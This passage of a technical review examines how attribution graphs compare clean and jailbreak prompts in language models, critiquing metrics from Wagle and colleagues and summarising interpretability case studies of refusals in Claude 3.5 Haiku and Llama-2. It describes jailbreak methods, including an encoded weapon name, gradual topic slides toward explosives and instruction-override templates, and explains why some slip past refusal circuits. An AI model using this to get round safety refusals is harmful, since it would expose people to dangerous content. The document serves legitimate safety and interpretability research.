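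The choice of output token matters because a graph explains only one prediction. A researcher can trace each prompt's most likely token, which shows what produced each output, or trace the same token in both graphs, such as the first word of a refusal, even if the model gives it a low probability on one of the prompts. Tracing the same token shows more directly why refusal became less likely. The standard pruning method weights several candidate tokens by their probabilities, so a node's influence can change just because probability moved from one candidate to another. Friedman and Song instead give one target token a weight of 1 in each graph, so a node's influence is its share of that token's attribution.

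Wagle and colleagues compared a request for a cake recipe with the same request plus an injected harmful instruction. The model's next token was a line break on both prompts, so a graph of that prediction may explain little except formatting. A later token, where an answer and a refusal would diverge, would be more informative to trace.

### Lining up positions

Each feature node belongs to one token position, so an attack that inserts a paragraph shifts the position of every node after it. A program that matches nodes only at equal positions will then count most of the original graph as removed and most of the attacked graph as new.

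Counting positions from the end helps a little, because chat models wrap each prompt in a fixed template. The last few tokens are therefore usually identical, and the answer starts right after them. For the rest of the prompt, the usual solution is to ignore position and give each feature one score per prompt. When Friedman and Song combine several phrasings of a fact, they add up each feature's scores over all positions. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), which groups features into supernodes, keeps the largest influence score. Swain and Dutta average the activations.

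The sum, average and maximum of a feature's activations react differently to prompt length. Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 on one token and 0 everywhere else, and an attack lengthens the prompt from 10 tokens to 60 without affecting the feature. The sum and the maximum stay at 6, but the average falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so the feature looks 83% suppressed. Suppose another feature has an activation of 2 on every mention of a common word, and the longer prompt has nine mentions instead of three. The sum rises from 6 to 18, while the maximum stays at 2.

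The maximum is probably the safest of these, though a longer prompt gives a feature more chances to reach a high value. Friedman and Song divide each prompt's scores by their median, which partly corrects for this. Birardi and Paulo write test prompts with the same structure and similar lengths, which someone studying real attacks usually can't do. Swain and Dutta report that inhibition of the features they studied rose under attack. Averaging over a longer prompt can't explain the rise, because it would have lowered the figure.

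Ignoring position also discards information. In a prompt injection, it matters whether a feature responded to the user's words or to the planted ones.

Wagle and colleagues keep positions but connect two features only if they are in consecutive layers at the same position. In a standard attribution graph, edges can also skip layers and can run from an earlier position to a later one through attention. Without edges across positions, no path between features can carry information from the words of an attack to a later token, which is a serious omission in a study of how attacks redirect computation.

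### Matching nodes by index or by similarity

Features are easy to match when the same transcoder is used for both prompts, because each feature keeps the same index, encoder and decoder. Friedman and Song match nodes this way, requiring the same feature at the same position.

Wagle and colleagues match by similarity instead. With x as the clean prompt and x̃ as the adversarial one, they pair each clean node i with the adversarial node j that has the highest cosine similarity to it:

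M(i) = argmax_j ⟨a_i(x), a_j(x̃)⟩ / ( ‖a_i(x)‖ · ‖a_j(x̃)‖ )

Wagle and colleagues discard any match with a cosine similarity below 0.5. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. But the paper defines a_i as the activation of a node, which for a transcoder feature is a single non-negative number. The formula gives 1 for any two positive numbers. For activations of 3 and 0.2, for example, it gives 0.6 / (3 × 0.2) = 1. Every active feature would therefore match every other perfectly, whatever they represent. The rule only makes sense for vectors, and Wagle and colleagues don't specify which vectors they used.

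Cosine similarity between two features could reasonably be computed from their decoder vectors or from their activations over a set of test prompts. The forum post that preceded Birardi and Paulo's paper, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, uses it to compare a feature's activation pattern on one prompt with its pattern on another. But in the post, clustering features by cosine similarity alone grouped many nodes that were related neither in function nor in meaning. A similarity of 0.5 is thus weak evidence that two nodes have the same function.

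The rule also allows several clean nodes to choose the same adversarial node. Requiring one-to-one matches would prevent this.

Matching by similarity helps when a concept moves to a near-duplicate feature, which matching by index would record as one loss and one gain. But a match can also mislead, because the same feature can play different roles on different prompts. Birardi and Paulo compared a graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas with one for the state containing Oakland. The graphs shared 148 features, and 117 others appeared in only one graph. Of the shared features, 119 were in the same supernode in both graphs and 29 were in different ones. Fifteen of those 29 had the label "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph. The Jaccard overlap is 0.56 (148/265) if every shared feature counts, and 0.45 (119/265) if only those with the same role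 count.

This pair was unusually similar. Across four sets of factual questions, the proportion of shared features that kept the same role ranged from 47.5% for books to 76.6% for state capitals. Birardi and Paulo suspect that their labelling rules handle literary names badly, so the figure for books may be too low.

Comparing supernodes deals with both problems if the labels are good. Birardi and Paulo tested their labels by suppressing the supernodes for one state and amplifying those for another. After searching for the best combination and strength for each pair, they redirected the model to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 cases. Intervening on features picked only by influence, with the same total influence, succeeded in 4.2%. The labels therefore capture something the model uses, at least for short factual prompts. But only 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph ended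 up in a supernode, and the forum post reports low confidence that the method would carry over to adversarial prompts.

### Counting the nodes that changed

The simplest summary of a comparison is what Wagle and colleagues call graph deviation:

Δ_G = 1 − 2·N_matched / (N_clean + N_adversarial)

With one-to-one matching, the deviation Δ_G is the proportion of nodes across both graphs that have no partner. Suppose the clean graph has 30 nodes, the adversarial graph has 24, and 18 match. The deviation is 1 − 36/54, or 0.33. The Jaccard overlap J is 18 / (30 + 24 − 18) = 18/36, or 0.5. Either number determines the other, since Δ_G = (1 − J)/(1 + J), so reporting both adds no evidence.

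Without one-to-one matching, the deviation can fall below 0, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1. For example, if the clean graph has 30 nodes and each matches one of only 10 nodes in the adversarial graph, the deviation is 1 − 60/40 = −0.5.

Deviation also depends on the relative sizes of the two graphs. In the cake example, the clean graph had 90 nodes and the adversarial one had 33. Even if all 33 matched nodes in the clean graph, the deviation would be 1 − 66/123, or 0.46. Wagle and colleagues report a similarity of 10.81%, which fits a Jaccard overlap with 12 shared nodes (12/111) and implies a deviation of 0.80. The difference in size could account for more than half of that deviation.

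Both graphs in this pair have exactly 80 edges, which more likely reflects how Wagle and colleagues pruned them than a change in the model's behavior. They take the identical counts, together with a fivefold rise in average edge weight, as a sign that the model concentrated its influence on fewer pathways. The paper describes keeping the 80 strongest edges per node, but 90 nodes with 80 edges between them look more like the result of a cap of 80 on the whole graph. The clean graph for a different prompt, about writing a poem, also has exactly 80 edges.

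Two further measures count the features that an attack appears to remove or add:

- N_suppressed is the number of clean nodes v for which a_v(x) > τ and a_M(v)(x̃) < 0.5 · a_v(x).
- N_emergent is the number of adversarial nodes v for which a_v(x̃) > τ and v has no clean partner.

The threshold τ is 0.005. The first formula is undefined for a clean node with no partner, so the natural fix is to treat its adversarial activation as zero. In the example with 30 clean and 24 adversarial nodes, 12 clean nodes have no partner. If activation also fell by more than half in 4 of the 18 matched nodes, the suppressed count is 16. The emergent count is 6.

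These definitions are asymmetric. A feature that falls from 10 to 4 counts as suppressed, but one that rises from 4 to 10 isn't counted at all. A fall from 0.006 to 0.002 counts as much as a fall from 60 to 20. These are also raw counts, so they grow with the size of the graph. When Wagle and colleagues ran their pipeline on 500 pairs of prompts about unrelated subjects, the average suppressed count was 713, compared with 2.8 in their main experiment. They warn that the two figures are not comparable. Dividing by the number of clean nodes would help correct for graph size.

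Friedman and Song use a more symmetrical measure for each node. Written for a clean and an adversarial prompt, it is

δ = (a_adversarial − a_clean) / max(a_adversarial, a_clean)

The score δ is −1 for a feature that vanished and +1 for a new one. A fall from 10 to 4 gives −0.6, and a rise from 4 to 10 gives +0.6. Nodes are ranked by the size of δ multiplied by the change in the node's influence on the target token, so a feature that vanished but barely affected the output ranks low. In the paper's data, δ was −1 or +1 for nearly every node, so the ranking depended mostly on the change in influence.

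They also found that checking only for presence or absence was far too permissive. After a single factual edit, 94.4% of the new graph counted as having appeared. They then set a minimum change, based on how much activations moved on prompts the edit shouldn't have affected, and the proportion fell to 14.0%. A study of attacks could set a similar minimum using harmless rewordings, since graphs differ somewhat even without an attack.

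### Paths and motifs

Node counts ignore how features connect. To measure connections, Wagle and colleagues define the weight of a path as the product of the edge weights along it:

A(p) = w₁₂ · w₂₃ · w₃₄ · …

They take the 20 strongest paths in the clean graph and calculate the relative change in each:

R(p) = |A(p; x̃) − A(p; x)| / (A(p; x) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Path rerouting is the average of R over these paths. If a path has edges of 0.5 and 0.4 on the clean prompt, its weight is 0.2. If the second edge drops to 0.1 under attack, the weight falls to 0.05, and R is 0.15/0.2, or 0.75.

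The formula measures only how much the clean graph's paths changed and ignores new paths, although its name suggests that computation moved from one route to another. A path that weakens scores at most 1 as long as its weight stays positive. The score of a path that strengthens has no upper limit, and a path that grows from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 2. An average above 1 therefore means that some of the clean graph's paths became stronger or changed sign. Three of the four successful jailbreaks in the main experiment scored above 1.

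Multiplying edge weights also magnifies small changes. The main experiment covered six layers, so a path could have up to five edges between features. If each of five edge weights rose by 20%, the path's weight would grow by a factor of 1.2⁵, or 2.49, and its score would be 1.49, the same as the highest score among the successful jailbreaks. An edge weight includes the activation of its source feature, so slightly higher activations along the path would be enough to produce this score, even if information took the same route.

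Inhibition causes another problem, because a path with one negative edge has a negative weight. If that weight weakens from −0.2 to −0.05, the formula as written gives 0.15/(−0.2) = −0.75, which would average to zero with the +0.75 from the earlier path. Dividing by the absolute value of the clean weight would fix this.

Vanished paths are the most serious difficulty. If a path of weight 0.2 disappears, its adversarial weight is 0 and the formula gives 1. But the computation that Wagle and colleagues ran compares only paths found in both graphs, and returns 0 when there are none. It returned exactly 0 for all 500 pairs with unrelated subjects. They reasonably present this as a limit on where the metric applies, but it means that an attack that destroyed every clean path would score the same as one that changed nothing. Partial losses could also be misleading. If 15 of the 20 paths vanished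 and the other 5 stayed the same, the formula would give an average of 0.75 over all 20 paths, but the average over the shared paths would be 0.

Scoring each vanished path as 1 would be better, but every unrelated pair would then score 1, which is no more informative. Reporting the number of vanished paths separately from the change in the surviving paths would make more sense.

Motif counts describe the local shape of the graph. Wagle and colleagues define a "vulnerability motif" as a subgraph with an especially large change in structure and activation, but their experiment counts two fixed three-node patterns. In a fork, one node has edges to two others, and in a chain, one node has an edge to a second and the second to a third. They found more forks and fewer chains in successful attacks, and suggest that jailbreaks create parallel pathways around safety checks that run in sequence.

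A node with k outgoing edges forms k(k − 1)/2 forks, one for each pair of those edges, so going from 4 edges to 8 raises the number from 6 to 28. A single node with 16 outgoing edges forms 120. A large increase in forks may therefore come from one well-connected feature, and the count doesn't show whether that feature is related to safety. Comparison with a random graph that has the same number of outgoing edges at each node wouldn't help, because its fork count would be identical. Looking at which nodes gained edges would be more useful.

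### A feature that vanishes

The earlier example of a target feature with a threshold of 0.5 shows what these measures miss. Suppose feature B, which inhibits the target, rises from 3 on the clean prompt to 6 on the adversarial one, and nothing else changes:

| Source | Clean contribution | Adversarial contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 × 0.5 = +2.0 | 4 × 0.5 = +2.0 |
| Feature B | 3 × −0.4 = −1.2 | 6 × −0.4 = −2.4 |
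| Error node | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sum | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The sum is now below the threshold, so the target disappears from the graph along with all its edges, including the edge from B that switched it off. Even if A and B stay in the graph because they affect the output in other ways, the graph doesn't show that they had opposite effects on the target.

If the nodes are matched by index, the target counts as suppressed, and the path from A through the target to the output disappears. B appears in both graphs and its activation increased, so it counts as neither suppressed nor emergent. The summary therefore includes the target's suppression but not the increase in B that caused it.

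To find the cause, a researcher has to calculate what the missing feature would have received. Swain and Dutta do this with two quantities that exist whether or not a feature f is active on a prompt P:

α_f(P) = e_f · r̄(P)

γ_f(P) = Σ_s |w(s→f)| · ā_s(P)

The first multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the average residual-stream vector, to measure how strongly the input drives the feature. The second adds up the inhibition from active features with negative edges into f. In the example, γ doubles from 1.2 to 2.4, which correctly points to B. (The weights in γ are direct products of decoder and encoder vectors, so it misses any inhibition that travels through attention.)

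Swain and Dutta count a feature as held down by others when α is positive and some of its inhibitors are active. They call such a feature suppressed, but "inhibited" is clearer because a feature can also be inactive for lack of input. Their test can miss stronger inhibition because the residual stream already includes whatever B wrote to it, so α is close to the net sum rather than the input before inhibition. With B at 5, the sum is 0.3 and the test would classify the target as inhibited, but raising B to 6 lowers the sum to −0.1, and the target would then appear to lack input. Adding up the positive and negative contributions separately, +2.3 and −2.4 in the second case, avoids this error.

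### From a difference to a cause

In the cake example, the two graphs apparently had only 12 nodes in common, yet the model predicted the same next token, so large structural changes can evidently leave the output unchanged. Small structural changes can also have large effects. Suppose refusal leads compliance by 2.5 logits, and two features support refusal, one contributing 0.2 logits and the other 3.0. Losing either feature adds one to the suppressed count. But losing the first leaves a margin of 2.3, and the model still refuses, while losing the second leaves −0.5, and the model complies.

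Weighting nodes by influence would separate these two cases, but influence is computed in the replacement model, so it still needs to be checked in the original model. Activation is a worse guide because, as Wagle and colleagues acknowledge, a strongly active feature may contribute little to the output. They chose the emergent features with the largest activations, and ablating the top three didn't restore refusal in any of the four successful attacks.

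Friedman and Song tested whether differences between graphs identify the nodes that matter. Across 24 factual edits, they scored nodes by these differences and changed the top 5% all at once in the unedited model. Changing nodes that had appeared typically raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, against 5.90 for the same number of nodes chosen only by their influence in the new graph. Changing nodes that had disappeared lowered the old answer's logit by 42.4, barely more than the 41.3 for nodes chosen by influence. With the minimum change applied, the difference score did worse than influence alone. A score based only on how a node's outgoing edges had shifted did no better than choosing nodes at random. These were factual edits to a small model, not attacks, but the results are a reason to distrust measures that rely on edges alone.

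In the example with B, a researcher would test causation on the clean prompt by raising B from 3 to 6 in the original model and checking whether the target switches off and the output changes. On the adversarial prompt, they would hold B at 3 and check whether the original behaviour returns. Swain and Dutta ran a test like the first, amplifying a feature's inhibitors on refused requests without changing the text. The feature's activation fell and the model complied with more harmful requests related to it. The same procedure with random features had no such effect.

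## Case studies of single prompts traced by hand

Similarity scores reduce a pair of graphs to a few numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead read the graphs directly. They traced individual prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku, then tested each explanation by changing features in the original model.

In most of these tests, Lindsey and colleagues set a group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activation, which does more than switch the group off. They had labelled and grouped the features before the tests, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results. The procedure holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on features before that layer, so they give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

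### An ordinary refusal

The first case is a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which together give off a toxic gas. Haiku will write one for either product alone but refuses to write one for the two together. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced that token.

In the graph, the names of the two products activate features for the danger of mixing them. These danger features, together with features that mark a conversation between a human and an assistant, activate features for harmful requests, then features for refusing, and finally features that promote "I". The danger features also activate features for warning the user, but the assistant and refusal features inhibit these through negative edges.

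The researchers suppressed three groups of features in turn:

- Without the danger features, Haiku wrote the advertisement. It did add a warning later, because the intervention didn't cover the product names in Haiku's own reply.
- Without the harmful-request features, Haiku didn't refuse, but it wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement.
- Without the human and assistant features, Haiku began with a warning instead of a refusal.

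The third result is the most impressive, because it would be hard to predict without the negative edges.

Lindsey and colleagues also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. These features fell into loose groups by meaning, which fits the later evidence that refusal involves more than one direction. Features for specific dangers, such as software backdoors, fed into general harmful-request features. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model first learns about many separate kinds of harm, and safety training then connects them to a general refusal.

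### A jailbreak that worked for one sentence

In the attack, the user encodes the name of a weapon in an innocent-looking phrase, then asks the model to decode the word and explain how to make the weapon, without reasoning first. Haiku wrote the word, gave one sentence of instructions and then refused to continue. For comparison, the researchers traced a direct request for the same instructions, which Haiku refused immediately.

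When the request named the weapon openly, the name activated general weapon features. These combined with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon, which then activated harmful-request features and led to refusal.

The graph for the first word of the reply to the coded request was quite different. Several pathways each promoted one or two letters, much as in the acronym example from *Circuit Tracing*, and their effects combined only in the output scores. The model never assembled the letters internally into the concept of the weapon, so nothing activated the refusal pathway. Haiku also misspelled the word about 10% of the time, which fits this explanation.

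Haiku still didn't refuse after writing the word, even though later steps had it as input. Features for the weapon and for requests for instructions were active, but the features for making the weapon were not. Two features that might signal harm reached only about 30% and 10% of the peaks they had reached on the open request. The next few words came mostly from copying and grammar.

A graph can't show why an inactive feature stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two prompts and hypothesized that attention had failed to combine the weapon with the request to make something. To test this, they activated one of the "making" features on the decoded word, at ten times the level it reached later in the reply. The model then began its next sentence with "I" 85% of the time and refused. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that activating more general features for the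 weapon, at multiples as high as 50, never raised the chance of refusal above 6%.

This contrast is the strongest evidence in the case because it rules out that any strong push on a related feature would have the same effect. It also suggests that the harmful-request features were inactive because they lacked their usual input, whereas the warning features in the bleach example received input but were inhibited. It doesn't establish that the missing feature would have caused a refusal at its natural strength.

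Haiku then restated the task in its own words, and the "making" features rose to about 80% of their level on the open request. Features for giving instructions, which promoted the next step, now competed with refusal features, which promoted "I" (probability about 5%). One word later, Haiku still refused in about 30% of completions. After it had named the first ingredient, the chance of continuing the list was above 99% at almost every point until the clause or sentence ended. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to grammar and consistency with what the model had already written. They based this conclusion on the likely alternatives at each position, so it relies less on the graphs than the earlier steps do.

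The refusal came at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However". In the graph for that word, harmful-request features combined with "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops. The researchers set the "new sentence" features to zero in two ways:

| Condition | Most likely next word | What Haiku did |
|---|---|---|
| No change | "However", 59% | Refused |
| Features at zero, attention patterns frozen | "I", 81% | Refused more directly |
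| Features at zero, attention free to change | "then", 98% | Continued the instructions |

The same change had opposite effects depending on whether attention could respond to it. The "new sentence" features therefore seem to permit refusal mainly by altering attention, which the standard graph leaves out. Anyone who compared only the graphs would have found the right features but misunderstood their role. The researchers also reworded the attack so that the reply would contain no sentence breaks. This made the attack somewhat more effective, as the explanation predicts.

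### The same refusal for a different reason

The team had originally planned a different comparison. In the April 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a less disguised version of the attack, which Haiku refused. They expected it to fall between the open request and the successful jailbreak.

The prompt's graph contained no features specific to making the weapon. The weapon features led almost directly to harmful-request features, and the word "make" contributed very little. If the graph was right, changing the verb should not prevent the refusal. Chen and Lindsey replaced "make" with "detect", which turned the request into a harmless safety question. Haiku still refused, and wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create a weapon. But it answered the same safety question when it was asked in plain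 language or in the disguise that had worked before.

The mistaken word "creating" was traced to a combination of features for the weapon and features for refusing. Suppressing the refusal features led Haiku to describe the question correctly. Suppressing the features that promote the weapon's name led it to write about an unrelated topic that it would also refuse.

Two refusals with similar wording thus had different causes, which a count of refusals would not have shown. Chen and Lindsey discovered this through the graphs but couldn't use them to explain it, because most of the input to the early harmful-request features came from error nodes. They speculate that the thin disguise resembles attacks the model learned to refuse in training, but found no direct evidence for this.

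### Familiar names and the default of declining

The refusal pathway in the jailbreak lacked input, but Lindsey and colleagues also found a pathway that gets plenty of input and that other features switch off. It contains the "can't answer" features from the earlier comparison of Michael Jordan with the invented Michael Batkin. The chat format activates these features, so Haiku declines by default when someone asks which sport Batkin plays. "Unknown name" features add to the effect, and they also seem to be active for any name unless inhibited.

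On the same question about Jordan, features for his name inhibited the "can't answer" features, both directly and through a group of "known answer" features. The two prompts differ only in the surname, so they make a much cleaner pair than a jailbreak and an open request. The main interventions gave these results:

| Name in the question | Change | Most likely start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Refusal, 99.7% |
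| Batkin | "Known answer" features × 5 | Chess, 51% (refusal 9%) |
| Jordan | None | Basketball, 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" features × 20 | Refusal, 54% (basketball 34%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" features × 20 | Basketball, 99% |

The last row contradicts the graph, in which "unknown name" features appeared to promote declining. The other interventions worked, but only at many times the normal activation. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

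The same circuit helps explain why Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the features for declining. Apparently the name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even though the model didn't have the answer. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made Haiku decline. Haiku also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors, but it invented a book by him when the researchers activated the "known answer" features.

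Something similar may happen in other models. According to the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the earlier study *Do I Know This Entity?* found corresponding features in that small Google model and tested them with interventions, but only in English.

Haiku can also decline questions it can answer correctly. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar describes asking it for the square root of 27. It normally answers correctly, but when told to act as a preschool pupil, it responded that it didn't know. The graph showed role-play features strengthening an "I don't know" pathway, with a feature for hard problems also contributing. Neither seems to be enough alone to make Haiku decline. It answered the same question when playing a graduate student, although the difficulty feature was active. It also answered as a preschool pupil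 when the number was 25 and the difficulty feature was inactive. Activating that feature made the preschool persona more likely to decline.

### Text that misleads a character counter

With the jailbreak, researchers started from an attack and looked for an explanation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) first studied how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, then used what they had learned to design harmless text that would mislead it. Choosing where to break a line is harder than it sounds, because the model receives tokens and has to work out how many characters each one contains.

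In the main example, lines are limited to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum". The word and the space before it need nine characters, but only eight remain. In the graph, features for the position in the line and the width of the previous line activate features for the distance to the limit. These combine with features for the planned word to activate a late feature that promotes a line break.

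The researchers also had to trace attention to understand the comparison between position and width. They found heads that attend to the previous line break and respond when the current count approaches the line width.

Haiku stores the count in about six dimensions of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues changed whether Haiku broke the line by replacing the values in those dimensions with the averages for other counts. Removing the count had a large effect only where the correct next token was a line break.

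The researchers then looked for other text that affects the counting heads. In files that list changes to code, some of these heads attend to the marker "@@" instead of the previous line break. When they inserted "@@" into the example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended partly to the marker. Haiku had originally predicted a line break with a probability of 0.79, but it no longer did so reliably. The marker also misled Haiku when the prompt explicitly asked it to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

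The researchers tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions to test whether any odd insertion would have this effect. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of those looked like code or delimiters. Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to change the prediction more.

This is better evidence than an explanation devised after the fact, because the researchers predicted which heads the marker would distract. The link between attention and the prediction across the 180 sequences is still a correlation. Restoring the original attention pattern on the altered text would test that link more directly. A standard graph would not show the distraction, because its attention patterns are frozen.

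### From one case to a rate

Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs and acknowledge that the sample is biased, since tracing gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions are good evidence that these mechanisms operate on the prompts in question, but weak evidence of how common the mechanisms are. Even if the jailbreak had been drawn at random from all successful jailbreaks, a single case would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a mechanism that occurs in only 5% of them. It wasn't, and attacks with simple explanations are probably easier to trace.

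Small changes to the prompt can also change the outcome. When the researchers replaced one word in the coded phrase, Haiku was very likely to refuse before giving any instructions. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces", meaning records of what happened on one input, not descriptions of a general algorithm. They report that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings on small open models, though mostly for simpler behaviour such as two-step factual recall.

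Anthropic has since tried attribution graphs in its safety assessment of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the jailbreak findings come from one model released in 2024. To estimate how often attacks work by keeping harmful-request features inactive, researchers would need to choose a set of attacks before seeing any graphs and report both failures and successes.

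## A paired experiment on thirty jailbreak attempts

In July 2026, Wagle and colleagues published the most direct comparison of clean and adversarial graphs. They ran 30 jailbreak attempts on Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model with 32 layers, and reported the failures as well as the four successes. For each attempt, they built one graph of the adversarial prompt and one of a harmless clean prompt, then checked whether any of four measures of the difference between the graphs was associated with success.

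Only path rerouting correlated with jailbreak success. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks send computation around a model's safety mechanisms instead of switching them off. Their own follow-up checks make that conclusion hard to accept, though the correlation may be worth pursuing.

### Which attacks worked

Wagle and colleagues sorted the attempts by keyword:

| Type of attack | Attempts | Successes |
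|---|---|---|
| Sliding from a harmless topic to a harmful one | 10 | 3 |
| Telling the model to ignore its instructions | 4 | 0 |
| Claiming a special mode | 4 | 0 |
| Hypothetical or educational framing | 4 | 0 |
| Playing a named character without rules | 3 | 0 |
| Asking for two personalities at once | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

The blunt attacks all failed, probably because Llama 2's safety training covered these well-known templates. The attacks that worked changed topic gradually. One started with cooking, moved to chemistry and ended with explosives. Another went from gravity to falling to the collapse of a building, and a third from climate change to cyberattacks. The success listed under "other" went from space exploration to rocket propellants, so it belongs with the gradual attacks too. The clean prompt in the gravity pair asked only for an explanation of gravity.

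To build the graphs, Wagle and colleagues trained a separate 4,096-feature transcoder for each layer. Because of memory limits, the main graphs cover only the first six layers (0 to 5).

### The correlation with success

A correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and the p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two quantities were unrelated. Wagle and colleagues calculated both for their main graphs and later for graphs of layers 0 to 15:

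| Measure | r, layers 0–5 | p | r, layers 0–15 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.010 | 0.213 | 0.258 |
| Graph deviation | 0.210 | 0.264 | −0.119 | 0.532 |
| Emergent features | 0.163 | 0.389 | −0.111 | 0.561 |
| Suppressed features | −0.127 | 0.503 | −0.180 | 0.341 |

In the main graphs, path rerouting is the measure most clearly correlated with outcomes. Its correlation of 0.461 means that it accounts for about 21% of the variation in outcomes. Testing four measures raises the chance of a lucky result, but the p-value is still about 0.04 after multiplying it by four to correct for this.

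Contrary to the text, the published confidence intervals for two of the other three measures also exclude zero. The standard formula for 30 pairs gives intervals that include zero for all three, which agrees with their p-values. Either the published intervals come from a different calculation or some of them are wrong.

The same formula gives a range of about −0.47 to 0.24 for the correlation for suppressed features. With so few successes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderately strong relationship. The count also includes every feature that weakened, whatever it represents, so it can't show that safety features stayed active during successful attacks. In five other models, Swain and Dutta looked at features that refusal depends on and found that jailbreaks suppress them.

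### A perfect cut-off for eleven attacks

The result is much stronger for the sliding attacks alone. Among the ten identified by keyword, rerouting correlates with success at 0.865 (p = 0.001). Wagle and colleagues then added the rocket propellant attack. In this group of 11, the four successes scored 0.88, 1.14, 1.20 and 1.49 and the seven failures scored between 0.12 and 0.67, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates them perfectly.

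The harmful topic doesn't seem to explain this. An attack that shifted from cloud formation to explosives scored 0.63 and failed, while one that shifted from cooking to explosives scored 1.49 and succeeded. If rerouting were unrelated to success, the four successful attacks would rank as the top four of 11 by chance only once in 330 times.

That figure is less impressive because Wagle and colleagues didn't choose the group and the cut-off in advance. They formed the group after seeing which attacks had worked, and moved one attack into it partly because it had worked. They then put the cut-off in the gap between the two sets of scores. They acknowledge that 11 attacks are few and that the pattern needs replication.

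The cut-off also can't work for all 30 attempts. Their average score was 0.641. Subtracting the 11 published scores leaves an average of about 0.63 for the other 19 attempts, all of which the model refused, compared with 0.37 for the seven failed slides. For the overall correlation to be as low as 0.461, the scores of the 19 must also be widely spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. If no score is negative, at least one of the 19 must then be higher than 0.88, the lowest score of any successful attack. A developer who used the cut-off to screen prompts would therefore have to know the type of attack first.

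### Ten tokens of evidence

All of these correlations depend on four successes, so it matters how Wagle and colleagues identified them. They generated ten tokens of each reply and looked for refusal language. There is some support for using so few tokens. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, found that models with safety training show at the very start of a reply whether they will refuse, and generated only four to eight tokens to check.

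The reply about the collapsing building is less clear. The model began to speak as an engineering consultant who "must point" something out, but the ten tokens ended there, and the next words could have been a warning. Wagle and colleagues add in a footnote that longer replies continue with technical content, but that content could still be harmless. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) includes "As an", the opening words of this reply, in its list of refusal phrases, so a researcher using that list would have recorded a refusal.

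If this attack is relabeled as a failure, the correlation in the published scores falls from 0.461 to about 0.40, and the p-value rises to about 0.03. The perfect separation also disappears, because a failed attack with a score of 1.14 would rank above a successful one with 0.88.

Searching answers for refusal phrases, or keyword matching, is generally a poor way to recognise a successful jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three models. For Llama 2-7B, keyword matching gave an average success rate of 45%, while a second language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing gave 10%. Nguyen and colleagues caution that nobody had validated their version of this judge, so the lower figure may also be wrong. But *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also reports that keyword matching agrees poorly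 with human judgments, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that every false positive directly raises the success rate.

Some of the 26 failed attacks might also work on another try. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests once, without any jailbreak, the judge found no harmful answers. After 100 tries at each request, with some randomness in the choice of words, it found a harmful answer for half of them. It would be better to correlate the graphs with a success rate over many replies than with a single yes or no.

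### Forks and shrinking graphs

Wagle and colleagues found an average increase of 67.5 forks in successful attacks, but the increase varied widely. The cooking attack went from no forks to 112, while the gravity attack went from two to six.

The failed attacks described in detail had smaller graphs than their clean prompts. In one, the clean prompt asked for a poem about nature and the adversarial version added an instruction to ignore everything before it. The graph shrank from 29 nodes to 14 and from 80 edges to 19. All 19 remaining edges corresponded to strong edges in the clean graph, so the attack seems to have removed pathways without creating new ones. The graph in the cake example also lost most of its nodes.

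Wagle and colleagues take this to mean that failed attacks generally simplify the computation and successful ones make it more complex. But both failed examples told the model to ignore earlier instructions, and none of the successful attacks did, so the difference could come from the type of attack rather than from whether it succeeded. Comparing successful and failed slides would be a fairer test.

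The nodes in the cake example come from layers 25 to 31, so it isn't direct evidence about the main graphs, which stop at layer 5. Wagle and colleagues also treat the attack as a failure because the next token was a line break on both prompts, but a line break can come before a harmful answer too.

### Adding ten layers

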